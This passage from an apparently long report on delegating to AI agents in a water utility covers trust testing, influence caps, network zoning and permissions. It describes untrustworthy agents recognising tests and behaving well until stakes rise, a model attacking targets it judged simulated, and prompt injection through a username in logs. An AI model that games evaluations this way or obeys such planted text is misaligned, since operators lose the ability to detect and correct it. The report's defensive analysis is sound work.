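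Its acceptance test passes 98 per cent of trustworthy agents and 40 per cent of untrustworthy ones. The update is easiest to follow if we imagine 1,000 agents.

| Stage | Untrustworthy agents left | Trustworthy agents left | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one pass | 40 | 882 | 4.3% |
| After a second, independent pass | 16 | 864 | 1.8% |
| After a second, fully correlated pass | 40 | 882 | 4.3% |

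After the first test, 922 agents remain, of which 40 (4.3 per cent) are untrustworthy. A second test that catches different faults removes 60 per cent of those 40. If the second test is fully correlated with the first, every remaining agent passes again and the company learns nothing. A second test that only reworded the first test's 50 questions would be close to fully correlated.

A failed test is stronger evidence but still leaves doubt. Of the 1,000 agents, 60 untrustworthy and 18 trustworthy ones would fail the first test, so an agent that fails has a 77 per cent probability of being untrustworthy. If the company rejected every agent that failed, nearly a quarter of those rejected would be false foes, meaning trustworthy agents mistaken for untrustworthy ones.

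### Shared faults, new versions and recognised tests

The arithmetic so far assumes independence, but copies of one model are far from independent. Littlewood and Strigini report from several experiments that even programs written by separate teams for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and copies of one model are not even developed separately. If the company gives the same 300 situations to each of 100 copies, it can count 30,000 clean runs. In the extreme case where all copies respond alike, these provide only as much evidence as 300 runs, and the upper bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, so the correct bound lies between these figures, but testing new situations adds more evidence than testing new copies.

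Shared faults also make it less likely that at least one agent is untrustworthy, but more likely that all of them are. Suppose the company used five agents for its five tasks, each with a 10 per cent chance of being untrustworthy. If their faults were independent, the chance that at least one was untrustworthy would be 41 per cent, and the chance that all were would be 1 in 100,000. If all five ran on one model and any fault lay in the model, both chances would be 10 per cent, because the fault would affect every task at once.

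Evidence also becomes less reliable when the developer updates the model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse it might make a program, and that only a long clean run after the fix restores confidence. In a mild example from the Astra card, the monitor flagged most kinds of bad behaviour less often than with Sol but flagged searches for credentials more often. An operator that moved from Sol to Astra because of the overall improvement could see more of the behaviour that matters to it. The product's name may not show that the model has changed, since OpenAI notes that a model already on sale may now exist in a later version than the one it tested at launch. The operator should record the exact version, instructions and tools behind each result. If any of them changes, it can still use the old runs to inform its prior,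 but it has to restart its count of clean runs.

The third weakness is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can see part of this in the reasoning that many models write before they act. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. Anthropic had the same difficulty a year earlier with Claude Haiku 4.5. It chose not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because it did not trust those results to represent how the model would behave in real extreme scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

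Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute suggested that Astra may have attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were simulated. If so, the 12 per cent figure overstates the risk. But other models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before doing harm, so an agent's belief that its surroundings are simulated provides little reassurance. OpenAI tried to measure the effect of recognition by excluding the replayed coding tasks in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still received 57 per cent fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, which suggests that stated awareness of testing did not explain the improvement. This check would miss cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

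If half of all untrustworthy agents recognised the water company's acceptance test and behaved well for its duration, untrustworthy agents would pass 70 per cent of the time. One pass would then lower the probability that the company's agent is untrustworthy only from 10 to 7.4 per cent. If all untrustworthy agents did this, the probability would stay at about 10 per cent however many tests the company ran.

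### Testing an agent that cannot tell a test from the job

An operator could avoid this problem if it were able to hide which tasks were real. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses how much that would help. In its model, an agent is either aligned or misaligned, and it can do a task well or badly. The operator puts the agent through *N* tests that look exactly like the real task and wipes its memory after each one. Under the simplest policy, the operator gives it the real task only if it did well in every test. The agent understands this arrangement but never knows whether it is doing a test or the real task.

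A misaligned agent gains *R* if it does the real task badly, loses 1 if it does it well, and gets nothing if the operator never deploys it. If it always behaves badly, it never gets the job. If it always behaves well, it gets the job and then does what it least wants to do. Its best course is to behave well with some probability *p* each time. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing every test multiplied by what it can expect at work:

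*p*ᴺ × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*]

This is highest when *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). If an agent gains nine times as much from bad work as it loses from good work, *R* = 9. With ten tests, it behaves well 82 per cent of the time and has a 13 per cent chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, it behaves well 88 per cent of the time, but its chance of passing them all falls to 0.2 per cent. It never behaves well more than 90 per cent of the time, however many tests there are, so an operator who runs enough tests will almost certainly catch it, while an aligned agent will pass them all.

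Chen and colleagues show that if good work is valuable enough compared with the harm from bad work, the operator can do even better with a more lenient policy that deploys misaligned agents too and rewards them for behaving well most of the time. With *R* = 9, this would still mean bad work about one time in ten. That rate would be unacceptable for chlorine dosing, where the only sensible aim is to screen misaligned agents out.

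The result depends on several demanding assumptions:

- The tests must look real. The agent may notice some clues, but each clue it could see at work must also keep turning up in the tests. One sign that appears only at work is enough to break the guarantee.
- The operator must recognise bad work in a test every time. That is plausible for an excessive chlorine dose, and much less so for a maintenance plan whose faults take months to appear.
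- The agent must forget. If it remembers earlier tests, the operator can still keep it guessing by randomising how many there are, but only by committing to deploy it at the chosen moment, even if a misaligned agent would then be certain to do harm.
- The agent must act strategically and consistently, which real models may not do.

An operator can wipe an agent's memory fairly easily by restarting it from the same saved state. Making the tests look real is much harder. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real ending from pairs of real and replayed coding tasks, the model chose the replayed one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart. The water company could replay its own recorded sensor readings through the interface the agent uses at work, but an agent that adjusts a pump and sees no change in pressure may infer that it is being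 tested.

### What a clean record on low-stakes work justifies

Chen and colleagues also show that if agents know when they are being tested, aligned and misaligned agents both do whatever gets them deployed, so the test is worthless. A record of low-stakes work can be uninformative for the same reason. An agent that moves from summarising logs to setting chlorine doses receives new tools and instructions, so it will almost certainly notice that more is at stake. If it has been waiting for such a chance, its earlier record will look just like a trustworthy agent's.

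Suppose the company splits its 10 per cent prior into a 9 per cent chance that the agent is careless or misaligned in a way that would show up in any job, and a 1 per cent chance that it would behave perfectly until it could do serious damage. A long clean record on log summaries eventually rules out nearly all of the 9 per cent but none of the 1 per cent. The probability that the agent is untrustworthy therefore levels off at about 1.1 per cent (0.01/0.91), whether the agent has summarised 30,000 logs or 30 million. That remaining risk hardly matters for log summaries. But if such an agent would send a harmful dosing command at its first opportunity, letting the agent send dosing commands carries an expected loss of about $220,000.

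The 1 per cent is invented, and no published evidence would let the company replace it with a reliable figure. But unless the company can set it at zero, the estimated risk has a floor. The clean record justifies leaving the agent on log summaries, and probably giving it more of them. It also justifies some confidence that the agent follows instructions and stays within its permissions, so the company has reason to try it on slightly harder work if it widens the agent's access in stages. Before the agent sets a chlorine dose, the company needs evidence of how it handles dosing, starting with tests that use replayed data and keep its commands from reaching the equipment.

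## Deciding how many decisions the agent may influence

The water company's agent has passed one test, but there is still a 4.3 per cent chance that it is untrustworthy, and further testing may never reduce that to zero. The company can use the agent anyway if it limits how many decisions the agent can influence. If the limit is low, the company gives up most of what a good agent could contribute, which is the loss from a false foe, but a high limit exposes the company to a false friend. Economists have analysed this trade-off in some detail, mostly with medical examples.

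### Advice counts as influence

An agent that only makes recommendations can still have influence, even if a person makes every decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, explains why, using a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options can therefore gain real authority while managers still approve every decision. A planner at the water company who approves the agent's list of ten pumps to inspect has formally made the decision, but may never have thought about the pumps the agent left out.

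Wrong advice also misleads experts. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, cite a study of mammogram readings in which incorrect AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate. Advice can also do harm indirectly, by changing what people check next. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then chooses how much more information to pay for. The advice affects both what she knows and what she looks up, so her final decision may be better or worse than it would have been without it. For example, a planner who reads "no faults found" might cancel a site visit that would have revealed a fault.

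### A treatment decision with an unknown adviser

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses how much influence to give an AI that is either fully aligned or fully opposed. In the paper's model, a designer decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer therefore treats any patient who is at least 50% likely to need the treatment.

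From past data, the designer knows what share of patients in each group needs treatment, but not which patients. The designer can show the AI another attribute, such as the timing of a patient's irregular heartbeats. The designer knows how common the attribute is, but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI has that information and reports a relationship to the designer, who then chooses which patients to treat based on the report. An aligned AI reports the true relationship, while an opposed AI reports whatever will do the most damage.

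The AI's report has to agree with what the designer already knows. It must use the true frequency of the attribute, and the need it describes must add up to the known overall share. If the data show that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, the designer can tell that a report of 60 per cent is false. An opposed AI can still make any false report that meets both conditions.

In the opening example, 40 per cent of patients need treatment. Without the AI, each patient has a less than even chance of needing treatment, so the designer treats nobody and the payoff is 0. The attribute splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the 40 per cent are exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the payoff is +0.4.

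In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but an opposed AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with the data. The designer treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need treatment, and the payoff is −0.6.

An opposed AI has less room to lie when fewer patients need treatment. Suppose 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI an attribute that only 1 per cent of patients have. The AI can persuade the designer to treat that 1 per cent, for a payoff of +0.01 if they all need it and −0.01 if none do. It can't get the other 99 per cent treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be 49.5 per cent of all patients, and the designer knows that only 25 per cent do.

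An attribute that picks out 25 per cent of patients raises the best case to +0.25, if it marks exactly those who need treatment, and lowers the worst case to −0.25. The other 75 per cent are still safe, because half of them would be 37.5 per cent of all patients, more than the 25 per cent who need treatment. This protection holds as long as fewer than a third of patients need treatment. At one-third, the AI could plausibly claim that half of the other two-thirds need it.

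### Trust, distrust and hedging

Each attribute the designer might reveal gives one worst-case and one best-case payoff. Fudenberg and Liang plot these pairs and keep the ones that no other choice can improve on in one respect without doing worse in the other. The resulting line is the frontier, and it has two ends:

- At the distrust point, the designer reveals nothing useful and follows the past data, so both payoffs are the same.
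- At the trust point, the designer reveals an attribute that would let an aligned AI pick out exactly the patients who need treatment.

For the 25 per cent group, the frontier is a straight line from (0, 0) to (−0.25, +0.25), so each increase in possible gain brings an equal increase in possible loss.

For the 40 per cent group, the line bends at what Fudenberg and Liang call the hedge point. There, the attribute marks just under 20 per cent of patients, and the AI still can't get the others treated, because half of them would be more than 40 per cent of all patients. The payoff is then about −0.2 in the worst case and +0.2 in the best. If the attribute marks more patients than that, an opposed AI can choose which side of the split gets treated. Moving from the hedge point to the trust point raises the best-case payoff by 0.2 but lowers the worst-case payoff by 0.4.

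The designer chooses among these points by giving the worst case a weight of *α* and the best case a weight of 1 − *α*. The weight *α* can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned.

| Choice for the 40% group | Worst case | Best case | Weighted payoff | Best choice when *α* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 − *α* | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4*α* | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
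| Distrust | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

With several groups, a designer who grows more worried reduces the AI's influence one group at a time, starting where doing so gives up the least benefit. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a hospital with one group in which 65 per cent of patients need treatment and another in which 52 per cent do. In the 65 per cent group, the AI still influences 30 per cent of cases under hedging, so the designer hedges there once *α* passes 12.5 per cent. In the 52 per cent group, hedging would leave the AI only 4 per cent of cases and give up nearly all the benefit, so the designer doesn't hedge there until *α* reaches about 48 per cent. When *α* reaches 50 per cent, the designer stops using the AI in all groups at once.

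Maximising the weighted payoff therefore does not justify a cap. In the 25 per cent group, a designer with that aim trusts the AI fully when *α* is below a half and distrusts it fully when *α* is above a half. Showing the AI an attribute that marks 1 per cent of patients is never better than both options. A cap makes sense for a designer who can't accept more than a certain amount of harm, whatever its probability. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10 per cent, the attribute should single out no more than 10 per cent. Operators of essential services are often in this position, since some losses would be intolerable even if unlikely.

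### Limiting what the information can reveal

The designer can also improve the trade-off by limiting how informative the attribute is. In June 2026, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) presented a revised model that puts more emphasis on this. The designer fixes how many patients in each group will receive treatment, and the AI picks them instead of reporting a relationship. An opposed AI can then mislead the designer about who needs treatment but not about how many do. In the 40 per cent group, the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, and the hedge point disappears. The designer does at least as well as in the 2025 version.

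Fixing the number of treatments limits the harm, but each unit of possible gain still comes with a unit of possible loss. Limiting the AI's information can work better. In one example, four-ninths of patients would benefit from treatment and the designer puts a weight of five-eighths on the worst case. If the AI has unrestricted information and treats four-ninths of patients, the payoff is +4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. The weighted payoff is −1/9, so the designer would do better to ignore the AI.

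Suppose instead that the designer chooses information that can prove a patient would benefit but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one-third. The AI may treat one-sixth of patients. In the best case they all benefit, for a payoff of +1/6. In the worst case the AI picks the least suitable patients it can identify, but a third of them benefit anyway, so the payoff is only −1/18. The weighted result is +1/36, which is small but positive.

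The limit is lopsided because an aligned AI needs to find the patients who would clearly benefit from treatment, while an opposed AI does the most damage if it can find those whom treatment would clearly harm. The 2025 version leads to similar advice. In groups where few people need treatment, the designer should reveal attributes that identify a rare segment with high need and leave everyone else lumped together. Little can go wrong in that segment because it is small. In groups where most people need treatment, the designer should instead reveal information that identifies the few who don't.

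These limits also change the order in which a cautious designer stops using the AI. The revised version compares three age groups. The last column is derived from the model, assuming the designer chooses the best limits for each group.

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Distance from one-half | Designer stops using the AI when the worst-case weight reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 10% | 40 points | 56% |
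| 40–75 | 70% | 20 points | 71% |
| 18–39 | 44% | 6 points | 90% |

The designer stops using the AI first where the right decision is already fairly clear, and last where it is close to 50-50. In the youngest group, the designer can choose information that guarantees a success rate of up to 44 per cent among whichever patients the AI picks. In the oldest group, the designer can guarantee at most 10 per cent, because only 10 per cent of patients would benefit.

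### The same idea at a water company

Nobody has tested this model on infrastructure, so this example is an analogy. Suppose the water company has 400 pumps, and its records show that about a quarter of them need an early overhaul. The agent recommends which pumps to overhaul, and the planner follows its advice. The records correspond to the past medical data. Based on them, the planner expects about 100 overhauls, so if the agent recommends 250, the planner knows something is wrong.

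If the company lets the agent's advice affect only four pumps and schedules the rest by its usual rules, the agent can cause at most four harmful changes, which would cost $80,000 at $20,000 each. If the agent can influence 100 overhauls, the maximum cost is $2 million. The cap limits how many decisions the agent's output can affect, so it works whether the agent changes the schedule itself or only advises.

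In the model, every mistake causes the same loss, whereas one of the four pumps might supply a hospital. The company should therefore cap the total possible loss, and count each critical pump at the loss its failure could cause, not at the average. It should also count indirect influence, because an agent that writes the condition reports for all 400 pumps can sway all 400 decisions, even if it formally recommends only four overhauls. And if several copies of the same AI model each have an allowance of four pumps, one shared fault could use up all the allowances at once.

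The lesson about information applies less exactly here. The agent needs vibration readings that show which pumps are close to failure. It has much less need for a list of the pumps whose removal would cut off the most customers, which is the information a hijacked agent would find most useful. The company can keep that list with the planner, who checks the agent's recommendations against it.

### When harm outweighs benefit

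In the medical model, a wrong treatment does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. Harm and benefit are rarely equal in infrastructure. A good pump setting might save some electricity, while a bad one can burst a main.

Dworczak and Smolin give a simple rule for unequal stakes. In their model, an adviser is truthful with a known probability and otherwise may say anything, and the person receiving the advice wants the best guaranteed result. Suppose she has no information of her own and faces a choice between acting and not acting. Let *G* be the expected gain from acting in all the cases where the adviser's information favours it, and *L* the expected loss from acting in all the cases where it doesn't. She should follow the adviser only if the probability that it is aligned exceeds

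max(*L*, *G*) / (*L* + *G*)

The threshold is one-half when *L* and *G* are equal, and it is never lower. It rises to 91 per cent when the possible loss is ten times the gain, and to 99 per cent when the loss is a hundred times the gain. She follows all of the adviser's advice above the threshold and none of it below.

The water company's agent has a 95.7 per cent chance of being trustworthy after one test, so the company could follow its advice blindly only if the possible loss were less than about 22 times the gain. If opportunities for good and harmful actions are equally common, this ratio gives the least that a good action must be worth in each task. The last column of the following table shows the same calculation using the earlier rates of harm, which were one action in 1,000 for an untrustworthy agent and one in 100,000 for a trustworthy one.

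| Task | Loss from one harmful action | Value needed if a bad agent always does harm | Value needed at the assumed rates of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log summaries | $500 | $23 | $0.03 |
| Maintenance scheduling | $20,000 | $910 | $1 |
| Server updates | $400,000 | $18,000 | $21 |
| Pump settings | $2 million | $91,000 | $106 |
| Chlorine dosing | $20 million | $910,000 | $1,060 |

The two columns differ by a factor of more than 800, so the assumption about how a bad agent behaves matters far more than another round of testing. The worst case is clearly too pessimistic for ordinary faults, since an agent that did harm at every opportunity would be shut down within a day. But the assumed rates are too optimistic for chlorine dosing, where the company can't confirm them by testing. It seems reasonable to rely on measured rates for log summaries and maintenance, where staff can see and correct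 mistakes, and to plan for something close to the worst case in dosing.

Fudenberg and Liang's model is also pessimistic because its worst case combines an opposed AI with the least favourable relationship between the attribute and the need for treatment. An appendix to the 2025 version separates the two. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that the relationship is unfavourable, the payoffs in the 25 per cent group become −0.05 with a misaligned AI and +0.20 with an aligned one, and the designer keeps using the AI until the probability of misalignment reaches 80 per cent. When the attribute does identify the patients who need treatment, the worst an opposed AI can do is call it useless, and the designer then ignores the attribute.

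The revised version also allows unequal gains and losses. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the designer treats only patients with at least a 90 per cent chance of benefiting. Most of the results still hold, but the designer now stays with the AI longest in groups close to that higher threshold, after adjusting for how far new information could move the estimate. Fudenberg and Liang don't work out the best limits on information for groups whose chance of benefiting is between 50 per cent and the new threshold. Many infrastructure decisions probably fall in that range.

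### Advice on a scale

Many decisions have more than two options, and then an operator can follow advice partway. Dworczak and Smolin show that the best cautious rule has a trust region, a range within which the person takes the adviser's report at face value. She treats any report outside the range as if it were at the nearest edge. In their medical example, a doctor combines her own judgement with an AI's estimate of the probability that a patient is sick. The width of the region depends on how likely the AI is to be aligned. With equal stakes, their formula gives these ranges:

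| Probability that the AI is aligned | Estimates the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even when the AI is 99 per cent likely to be aligned, the doctor treats a report of near-certainty as a probability of 92 per cent. This is because an aligned AI is seldom that certain, while an opposed one would often report extreme figures if the doctor acted on them. She can still become nearly certain, but only if her own evidence agrees.

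If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the whole range moves up, and the doctor gives more weight to warnings and less to reassurance. Likewise, a water company should accept an agent's warning about a pump more readily than its all-clear. For automated systems, Dworczak and Smolin suggest a practical version in which the AI acts within an approved range, and more extreme recommendations are either moved to the nearest edge of the range or sent to a person. The water company could, for example, accept small changes to a pump's speed and have an engineer review large ones.

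An adviser that is probably hostile can still be useful when there are many options and following wrong advice does no more harm than guessing wrong. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) gives the example of a prize behind one of *N* doors. A random guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*, so the advice is worth following if the adviser is more likely than that to be friendly. A crew looking for a leak among 20 similar valves could reasonably start with the agent's suggestion even if it gave the agent only a 10 per cent chance of being honest, provided that opening the wrong valve would not do serious damage, such as flooding a street.

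### Partly aligned agents and repeated decisions

Real agents are unlikely to be either perfectly loyal or trying to do as much damage as possible. Fudenberg and Liang list partial alignment as an open question, and other economists and philosophers have begun to study it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) note that people often delegate to someone with different interests, such as a financial adviser who charges higher fees than they would like, because the adviser knows more. They prove that delegating every possible decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment. Much less alignment can be enough for delegating a particular kind of decision, if the agent is accurate enough or can do things the person can't.

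This is a good argument for setting a separate limit for each of the water company's five tasks. An agent that gives too much weight to saving electricity might be excellent at scheduling maintenance but poor at choosing pump settings. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may face different problems than a person would, because it has more options. An operator that judges an agent only on the decisions its staff used to make could miss those problems.

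*Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a partly aligned agent that knows more than the person delegating to it, when that person can't say how likely each situation is. A narrow set of permitted actions prevents useful adjustments, while a wide one gives the agent too much discretion. The paper's rule chooses the set, sometimes at random, to minimize the largest expected loss across situations. Randomly changing what an agent may do would be hard to defend to a safety regulator, but the same trade-off applies to a fixed set.

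Partly aligned advisers may also give some people better advice than others. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that tilts its political advice and find that it gives better-informed people more informative and less tilted advice. If something similar holds in engineering, a company that lets its staff's knowledge fade could get worse advice from the same agent.

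Fudenberg and Liang also leave open what happens when the designer decides repeatedly. Early decisions would then provide evidence about the AI but could also cause harm. Chen and colleagues instead gather such evidence from tests before deployment.

Renewing a cap also weakens it. If the water company renews the agent's allowance of four pumps every month, the agent could make 48 harmful changes in a year, costing $960,000 instead of $80,000. The maximum loss depends on how soon someone would notice. If the planner reviews finished overhauls every three months and can tell which ones were unnecessary, the agent could make at most 12 harmful changes before the review, costing $240,000. If that is too much, the company can lower the allowance or review the work more often.

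## Placing the agent: access, network zones and physical limits

A cap limits how many decisions an agent can influence, but the damage from each decision depends on the agent's position, meaning what it can see, change and influence relative to the critical resources. For example, two agents might each be capped at four pumps. If one can only recommend overhauls and the other can switch the pumps off, only the second could immediately cut off a hospital's supply.

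### Five positions

| Position | What the operator gains | Harm that stays possible | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on copied data | Summaries, forecasts, searches of old records | Wrong advice, leaks of the copied data | A one-way link out of the plant |
| Reads live data | Early warnings | Missed or false warnings, leaks of current readings | Read-only access through an intermediate server |
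| Proposes changes | Worked-out plans for staff to use | A bad plan that someone approves | A check by a person, a simulation or both |
| Acts within fixed limits | Routine adjustments at any hour | Anything the limits allow, including many small steps | Limits that the agent cannot change |
| Acts directly | The fastest response, even to events nobody planned for | Anything the equipment can do | An independent safety system |

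The biggest step is from proposing changes to acting within fixed limits, because a person no longer sees each command before the equipment carries it out. The same loss of review can occur without any new permission if an engineer approves every proposal without reading it.

### Letting data out without letting commands in

The Purdue Model helps an operator trace how an agent's output could reach the machinery. It places sensors and actuators at the bottom and business networks at the top. In between, level 1 contains the controllers, level 2 contains the screens and supervisory software for one process, and level 3 contains site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past sensor readings.

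These layers protect equipment only if the operator controls the traffic between them. In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies described how to do this in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. It points to a method called zones and conduits, from an international standard for industrial security. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and lets the zones communicate only through defined paths, called conduits. Stricter rules inside a zone can limit a sensor to communicating with its own controller.

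An agent that works on past readings doesn't need a connection to the plant. NCSC recommends copying the historian over a one-way link to a buffer network between the plant and the office, where office systems can query the copy. CISA and its partners recommend the same pattern for AI, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant.

A data diode enforces the one-way flow in hardware, so nobody can reopen the return path by misconfiguring a firewall. However, NCSC warns that a diode controls only the direction of the data and doesn't check whether the data is safe. NCSC also advises against joining two opposing diodes with software, which would let the agent reply but restore the two-way connection that the first diode was installed to prevent. Data that leaves the plant can also leak. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, equipment inventories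 and safety documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years, so an agent that summarises logs shouldn't receive them.

Live readings can travel outward by the same route with less delay. If an agent has to query the equipment itself, a firewall that inspects each message can allow requests to read a value and block requests to write one. But even read requests could slow a controller down if the agent sends too many, because many controllers have little spare computing capacity, as NIST points out.

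### Checking a proposal before it reaches the plant

An agent that proposes changes can be most useful when something breaks in a way nobody planned for. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) covers ways to keep a plant running after a component fails. It finds that language models help most when recovery depends on plant knowledge that engineers haven't fully listed in advance, and when the choice is between broad courses of action rather than individual valve movements. In one arrangement it describes, the model plans the recovery but has no authority to carry it out. It also finds that researchers have seldom checked such plans against how the plant would physically respond.

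A digital twin, a simulation that runs in step with the real plant, can provide that check. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends testing each proposal on the twin and returning any failure to the model before a command goes out. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated distillation column and reports two weaknesses in its check. The check could not detect a disturbance that was just beginning, so a harmful proposal might pass. It also rejected operation at a target exactly on a limit, which would block some legitimate proposals.

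A twin also reflects only the conditions that someone has entered into it. If a contractor leaves a valve half shut and nobody records it, the simulation will show water flowing through it freely. An engineer who knows about the valve may catch the mistake, so a twin works better as an aid to human approval than as a replacement for it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent makes a tentative change before anyone approves it and reverses the change if approval is refused. This could work well for a maintenance schedule, but it would be useless for a pump setting that bursts a water main, because restoring the old setting would not repair the pipe.

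### Limits the agent cannot change

A limit in the control software stops an agent from running a pump above 80 per cent speed even if the agent ignores an instruction not to. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that runs a machine for coating mirrors. The machine's control software enforces limits on what the agent may do, and the agent cannot alter or select the measurements used to score its work.

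Nobody had tested this safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. The layer protects the machine but has no model of the coating process, so a command that is safe for the machine can still ruin the mirror. Similarly, a pump speed can be safe for the motor but too high for the pipe the pump feeds.

Limits on single changes should be combined with a limit on the total change. Suppose the water company lets its agent change a pump's speed by at most 5 per cent every 15 minutes. If the software measures each change from the current speed, the agent could make ten increases in two and a half hours and raise the speed by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without breaking the rule. Measuring every change from a fixed reference speed would keep the pump within 5 per cent of that speed.

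Physical limits are harder to get around. If a plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and its dosing pump can deliver at most 3 kilograms of chlorine an hour, the dose can't exceed 3 milligrams per litre, whatever the agent commands. But if the flow halves, the same pump can deliver 6 milligrams per litre, so the company also needs a device that cuts the dosing when the flow drops. A small pump also doesn't stop the agent from setting the dose to zero, so the company needs a separate low-chlorine alarm and a way to stop untreated water from leaving the plant.

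### Safety systems that override any command

Many hazardous plants have a second control system used only to prevent accidents. NIST describes a safety instrumented system as having its own sensors, logic and actuators, which bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. These systems are most common in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants. They often run independently of the ordinary controls, so a failure in those controls doesn't disable them. If an agent orders a dangerous pressure, the safety system shuts the process down whether the agent is hostile, mistaken or hijacked.

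The protection a safety system provides depends on its separation from the ordinary controls. Engineers used to isolate safety systems completely, but some modern designs exchange data with the ordinary controls or combine both in one device. Attackers have already deployed malware called Trisis, built to alter Triconex safety controllers, against at least one site in the Middle East. Someone had left the controller's physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. An agent should therefore have no path to the safety system's logic, its thresholds or the sensors it relies on.

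A safety system also protects only against dangers its designers foresaw, and shutting down can itself cause harm. A refinery can usually stop safely, but a water company that stops pumping will eventually leave hospitals without water. Its safe state may therefore be to keep running on fixed settings.

Researchers have tried letting language models act directly where little can go wrong. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a model that controlled a building's heating and cooling by reading the sensors and replying with a thermostat or fan setting. *Large Language Models in the Loop* suggests that models might eventually work closer to the machinery if a fast, certified filter checked every command. The filter would then guarantee safety, so the operator would still not have to trust the model.

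### Narrow and short-lived permissions

Network zones determine which machines an agent can reach, and permissions determine what it can do there. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation breaks this principle by letting an agent write anywhere on its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

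An allowlist would have prevented this. It names the tools and commands that an agent may use and blocks everything else, so the operator doesn't have to anticipate every harmful request. If the update agent had only been able to install approved packages, it could not have deleted a log.

Short-lived permissions limit how long a mistake or stolen credential can cause harm. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for one high-impact action at a time and checking authorisation at every request. In another of their examples, a customer-support agent keeps using approvals it received at start-up. An attacker who compromises one of its components can then reach account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

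Dividing duties among agents keeps any one of them from controlling a whole process. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. A water company could have one agent read emails and reports, where an outsider might have planted instructions, and a second agent send commands based only on a short form with fixed fields. NCSC applies the same principle to whole systems, advising that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over equipment.

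### How small permissions add up

Reviewers who approve an agent's permissions one by one do not examine what those permissions allow in combination. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two kinds of reach that such reviews can miss. An agent that cannot open sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it, and an agent may be able to influence other agents that have more access than it does.

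An agent can also control equipment through the data that the equipment relies on. Suppose the water company's maintenance agent can't send commands to any pump, but can edit the equipment database so that it can record sensor replacements. The controller for a storage tank takes the range of the tank's level sensor from that database. The sensor measures up to 10 metres and is reporting half its range, so the water is 5 metres deep. If the agent changes the recorded range to 20 metres, the controller calculates a depth of 10 metres, treats the tank as full and keeps the filling pump off. As customers draw water, the control room's screen shows twice the real depth, so a tank that looks half full is only a quarter full.

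The agent could also do this by mistake, for example by entering the wrong model number for a new sensor. The company can prevent it by storing sensor ranges where only an instrument engineer can change them. A separate float switch that starts the pump when the water is low would protect the tank even if the range were wrong.

An agent's links to other agents also extend its reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats every such link as two-way, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which can carry instructions. The water company's log summariser reads text that outsiders can write, such as the username in a failed login. If the summariser can message the update agent, an instruction hidden in a username could reach an agent that changes servers.

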